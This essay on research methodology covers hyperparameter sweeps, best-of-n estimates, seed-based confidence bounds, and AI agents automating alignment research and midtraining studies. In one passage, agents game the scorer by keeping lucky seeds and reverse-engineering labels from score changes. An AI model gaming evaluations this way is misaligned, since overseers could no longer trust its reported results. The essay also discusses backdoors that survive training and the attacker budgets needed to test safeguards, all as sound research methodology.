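Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed that the choice of search grid can decide a conclusion. They repeated a well-known experiment in which an image classifier did better with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than with Adam. When they swept the learning rate and left Adam's other settings alone, SGD again did better. When they also tuned epsilon, a constant added to the denominator in Adam's update, the difference disappeared.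 The first result was statistically significant, but a significance test only accounts for noise among the runs that were done, not for the effect of settings outside the grid.

They chose a range for epsilon by raising it until Adam's performance began to fall, and ended between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², while the usual default is 10⁻⁸. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient plus epsilon. When epsilon is this large, the gradient's size barely affects the divisor, and Adam behaves much like gradient descent with momentum, so the equal scores are unsurprising in hindsight. The narrower claim that Adam does worse on this task with its default epsilon would still have held.

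Cooper and colleagues trained 200 models per optimiser with random settings. They drew small samples of the results 10,000 times and recorded which conclusion the majority of each sample supported. About 79% of the draws went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, and 21% supported it. Cooper and colleagues suggest drawing a conclusion only when the agreement passes a threshold chosen in advance. With a threshold of 75%, they would reject the claim, and with 80% they would draw no conclusion.

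A sweep can also mislead if the team chooses settings by the wrong measure, as the Atari team did by judging them after a million interactions. Tuning on the test data is normally a serious fault, but it matters less for a negative result because it makes success more likely. In the main comparison by Fregonara and colleagues, tuning on the test data improved results by less than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of the 24 pairs of model and task.

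### Equal budgets and the best of n tries

A claim that one method does worse than another requires the same tuning budget for both. Otherwise the worse result may only reflect less tuning, as with AdamW in many papers on new optimisers. Equal budgets can double the resources a study needs. They can also mislead when one method has more settings to tune or needs far more compute for each run, as PPO does compared with DPO.

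A comparison at a single budget also leaves out what would happen at a different one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend plotting the best result that a researcher should expect after n tries. They estimate it from the random configurations that the researcher has already run:

E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of configurations that scored v or less. The part in brackets is the chance that the best of n tries scores exactly v.

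Suppose that five configurations of method A score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80, and that method B always scores 50. With two tries, the chance of getting A's 80 is 1 − (4/5)², or 0.36. Doing the same for the other scores gives an expected best of 48.8, slightly worse than B.

This calculation lets a researcher draw the same configuration twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this makes the estimate too low on average, so people may conclude that a method is worse than it is. The paper's correction averages over every set of n different configurations.

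| Tries | A, original formula | A, corrected formula | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 50 |
| 2 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 50 |
| 3 | 56.6 | 63.0 | 50 |
| 5 | 66.0 | 80.0 | 50 |

At two tries, the two formulas give different answers about which method is better. The corrected figure for five tries is the best observed score, so it depends on a single run and could easily be far off.

Such reversals happen with real data. When Dodge and colleagues trained models to judge the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, outperformed a neural network with fewer than ten tuning trials but did worse with more. They also re-examined a published finding that leaving the weights of ELMo, an early language model, unchanged works better than fine-tuning them. This held for budgets between about six hours and a day, but fine-tuning did better when the budget was ten days.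 They make no claims about budgets larger than those they ran, so a curve that has levelled off is not evidence that performance has reached its limit.

### A simple baseline and a limit on damage

An untargeted baseline, such as pirate training, guards against two errors. Without one, researchers may believe that a behaviour resists training when nobody has tried an easy remedy, or credit an elaborate method when almost anything would have worked. The baseline usually takes a few fine-tuning runs. The choice of baseline matters, since ordinary fine-tuning failed on most of the Llama backdoors that pirate training stopped. A baseline may also suppress a behaviour without removing its cause.

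Limiting how much ability a model may lose prevents a team from counting a broken model as a success. But a stricter limit also rules out more configurations, which makes the team more likely to report that nothing worked. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results with and without the limit, which takes no extra runs.

A floor needs precise measurements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that make models behave better. They rejected any method that put the 95% confidence interval for one of three ability tests entirely below the original model's interval. For a model that answers a fraction q of n questions correctly, the interval extends on each side by about

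1.96 √(q(1 − q)/n)

With 200 questions and q = 0.7, each interval extends 6.4 percentage points on either side of the score, so two intervals separate only when the scores differ by about 13 points. Chen's team report that their rule misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten methods they selected passed, although each lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Catching a 3-point drop with the same rule would take about 3,600 questions.

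### Longer runs and more seeds

A plot of the result against effort shows whether performance was still improving when the experiment ended. Making the plot takes very little extra work, because training software records most of the data anyway. If the run is too short, the plot can mislead in either direction, as happened with the Manufactoria puzzles and the returning Llama backdoors. Performance that has stopped improving with more training steps may also still improve with other kinds of effort, such as more data, a larger model or a higher learning rate.

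Running an experiment with several random seeds guards against bad luck, or against good luck when a developer is testing a safeguard. If something never happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

The bound is very loose for the number of seeds researchers normally use. If five seeds all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, and with three it could be 63%. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 seeds, all failing. Few teams can run a large model that many times, which is a reason to word the claim cautiously.

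The bound looks stronger for prompts because it is easy to run many of them. If 1,000 prompts produce no harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.3%, but a service that handles a million similar conversations could still give as many as 3,000. The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and an attacker will choose different ones.

Seeds can still mislead if every run shares a bad learning rate, or if an average hides the one success that an attacker needs.

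### Who does the tuning, and what they claim

A team that expects a method to fail may stop tuning it too soon, so it should give the method to someone who expects it to work, such as its developers, or pay outsiders for each success. The specialised game algorithms that Rudolph's team expected to lose would be good candidates for this check. The check requires time, access to the model and advance agreement on what counts as success. An eager tuner may report a success that depends on a lucky seed or a damaged model, so the team should repeat any success with new seeds and test the model's abilities. If the outsider has only a few days, another failure adds little evidence.

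Wording the claim to match the search requires no further experiments. "Fine-tuning cannot restore this knowledge" could become "none of 40 configurations, with learning rates up to 0.0001 and at most 1,000 steps, restored this knowledge in this model". The narrower wording keeps readers from applying the result to methods that nobody tried. This control fails if people drop the conditions when they cite the work, as happened with *Sleeper Agents*. A claim can also be too narrow to help with the decision somebody has to make, and then a wider search is needed.

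### Search by AI agents

A researcher's time used to be a good reason for a narrow search. It is less convincing now that AI agents can run experiments for days. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements as a guide. This stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. In the main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The score was

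(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

where each term is a model's accuracy, so 0 means no improvement on the weak teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. A week of careful tuning can therefore end far below what is possible, and reporting 0.23 as roughly the limit would have been badly wrong. The comparison does not measure relative skill, because the agents had more working hours, could invent new methods and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

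The agents cost about $22 an hour, including computing, so 149 two-hour tries would cost about $6,600. A team working with small models can often afford the search needed to find a solution that turns up about once in 50 tries. Each try on a very large model would cost much more.

Success on small models did not carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues tried one of their best methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. (The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls this the winning method, but the researchers describe it only as one of the top ones.) This negative result is also weakly tested, because the method depends on the model's own preferences between answers, and the team asked for these in only one way, as a single letter with no reasoning. They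 suspect a better way of asking would have helped.

Agents also produce false successes. Some of Wen's agents trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct labels from the change in score. Using agents to search makes finding a real solution more likely, but researchers have to confirm any solution on data the agents could not reach.

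The larger study by Chen and colleagues, from August 2026, had more of these protections. Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed 1,601 methods for reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For every kind of misbehaviour, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

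For seven of the ten, Chen's team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the human researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas, so their ideas were an untuned baseline. The agents' score was also the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The team acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

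They had more success with a production model than Wen's team did, perhaps because the agent worked on that model directly. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised the model's score on a behaviour audit to 65% in about 60 hours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is again the best of more than 50 attempts, measured on the same audit the agent was trying to raise the score on.

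As a control, a team could let these agents spend a fixed sum of money trying to remove a behaviour before it reports that training cannot remove it. The agents' failure would need careful interpretation, however, because their attempts are far from independent. For flattery, 98% of the methods in the August study used the same basic approach, so 150 failures would be much weaker evidence than 150 independent failures. Each method also had only about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, so the attempts would miss any solution that appears only after a day of training.

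Wen's team found that agents explored more widely and scored higher when each started from a different research direction. Chen's team tried something similar with ideas from human researchers, but it did not help. A team that uses agents as a control should at least report how varied the agents' attempts were.

### A current case: alignment midtraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the early training of models with 6.9 billion weights cut their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a language model into an assistant weakened the effect but did not remove it.

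In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a mostly negative result with a more capable model, similar to its o4-mini. The company trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. It trained a third copy on neither set. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

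On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two models given different kinds of extra documents did about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

| Control | What the post reports |
|---|---|
| Positive control | Partial: the documents changed answers to closely related questions |
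| Sweep | None: one collection of documents, in one amount, with no range of learning rates |
| Equal budgets | The same later training for all three models |
| Untargeted baseline | None: no model read the same amount of neutral text |
| Floor on ability | Yes: no significant differences on science and programming tests |
| Result against effort | Partial: scores during reinforcement learning, but not for different amounts of midtraining |
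| Seeds | One run for each condition |
| Tuning by someone who expects success | None |
| Claim that matches the search | Yes: limited to this kind of midtraining and this model |

The positive control shows that the midtraining worked in the narrow sense, so a bug that left the documents out of training is not a plausible explanation. Scores on almost all of the conversation tests rose during reinforcement learning, so those tests could detect changes. The post gives no example of a midtraining method known to improve scores on the agent tasks.

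The lack of neutral text matters most for the conversation tests. Training on either kind of document improved some scores, and OpenAI suggests that any text about AI alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model. Training a copy on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would show whether the improvement came from the subject or only from the extra training. Each condition had only one run, so chance could also explain some odd results. On one test, for example, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

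Kyle O'Brien, who worked on the original positive study, commented on drafts of the post. His comments are a useful check on the interpretation, but he did not tune the training. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, says that 340 million tokens may be too few, and lists other kinds of document to try. The evidence supports the conclusion that, in one run of this recipe, what the documents described did not improve this model's behaviour in realistic settings. It is too limited to support any conclusion about alignment midtraining in general.

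Later work does not settle the matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues reported a large reduction in harmful behaviour by agents, but they trained the model on documents about the principles a model should follow, and then on examples of good behaviour. OpenAI did neither, so both results can be correct.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used several of the controls that OpenAI's experiment lacked. Its models assigned ships' crews to trading voyages, either by following a fictional charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. The team trained a comparison model on the same amount of unrelated text. They varied midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, on models with up to 110 billion weights. They also set the prices so that the comparison model used each method about equally often, which left room for a change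 in either direction.

After midtraining on the charter and then training on examples that fitted both motives, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of those examples favoured the cheapest crew instead, the rate fell to 13%. The effect of midtraining was also much weaker when the team replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, which is broadly in line with OpenAI's finding. Midtraining had no effect on the smallest model, which had 4 billion weights, at any of the three amounts tested. Someone who tested only that model would have had a clear negative result, supported by a plot of results against the amount of midtraining.

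Baines and colleagues recommend training an existing chat model on the documents before any expensive run, as a quick positive control to see whether it picks up the behaviour at all. They skipped this at first and wasted working time and compute. Their own negative results still come mostly from one seed per condition, and they acknowledge that their training may not have been optimal.

### How much effort a decision needs

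A failure cannot show that an outcome is impossible under any conditions, because someone could always try harder. But safety decisions rarely require that much. They usually depend on whether particular people, with the means they are likely to have, could bring about the outcome, and a failure can be adequate evidence that they could not.

Cooper and colleagues call a conclusion trustworthy for a budget t if nobody with that much computing time could have steered the same procedure to both that conclusion and its opposite. They prove that, for one form of random search, the number of runs needed grows only as the square root of t if the possible search ranges do not differ too much. Guarding against a hundred times more computing time then takes about ten times as many runs.

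When the concern is an attacker, the evidence has to cover the number of tries the attacker can afford. Suppose that testers fail n times and an attacker will make m tries of the same kind. At the 95% upper bound, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.05^(m/n)

If the testers make only as many tries as the attacker (n = m) and all the testers' tries fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 95%, so the failures rule out very little. To lower that bound to 5%, the testers need about 58 times as many tries as the attacker, all of them failures. For an attacker who can make ten tries, that is nearly 600.

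This is a worst case that assumes testers search no better than attackers. In practice, testers can get more from each attempt by starting from a version of the model that never refuses, using the developer's own training data, or giving credit for partial success. OpenAI did some of these things with gpt-oss. Such advantages are a better use of money than hundreds of repeats and easier to defend than an arbitrary number of runs.

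The evidence required also depends on how easily the decision can be reversed. A failed run with a modest sweep is enough reason for a researcher to work on something else for a month. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if the tests were wrong. An open-weight release is irreversible, so it needs the widest search and the largest margin.

Some claims involve no attacker. A claim that training cannot remove a backdoor, for example, should be tested with the resources of the developer who has to remove it, up to the most money and lost model capability that developer would accept. A removal method too expensive for an academic lab may be routine for a company that spends millions on each model.

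The resources available to attackers also grow over time. The search that took Wen's agents five days and $18,000 in 2026 would have needed a team of skilled people a few years earlier. A claim that depends on what attackers can afford should therefore be dated, and developers should repeat the tests when better models or cheaper computing make stronger attacks affordable.
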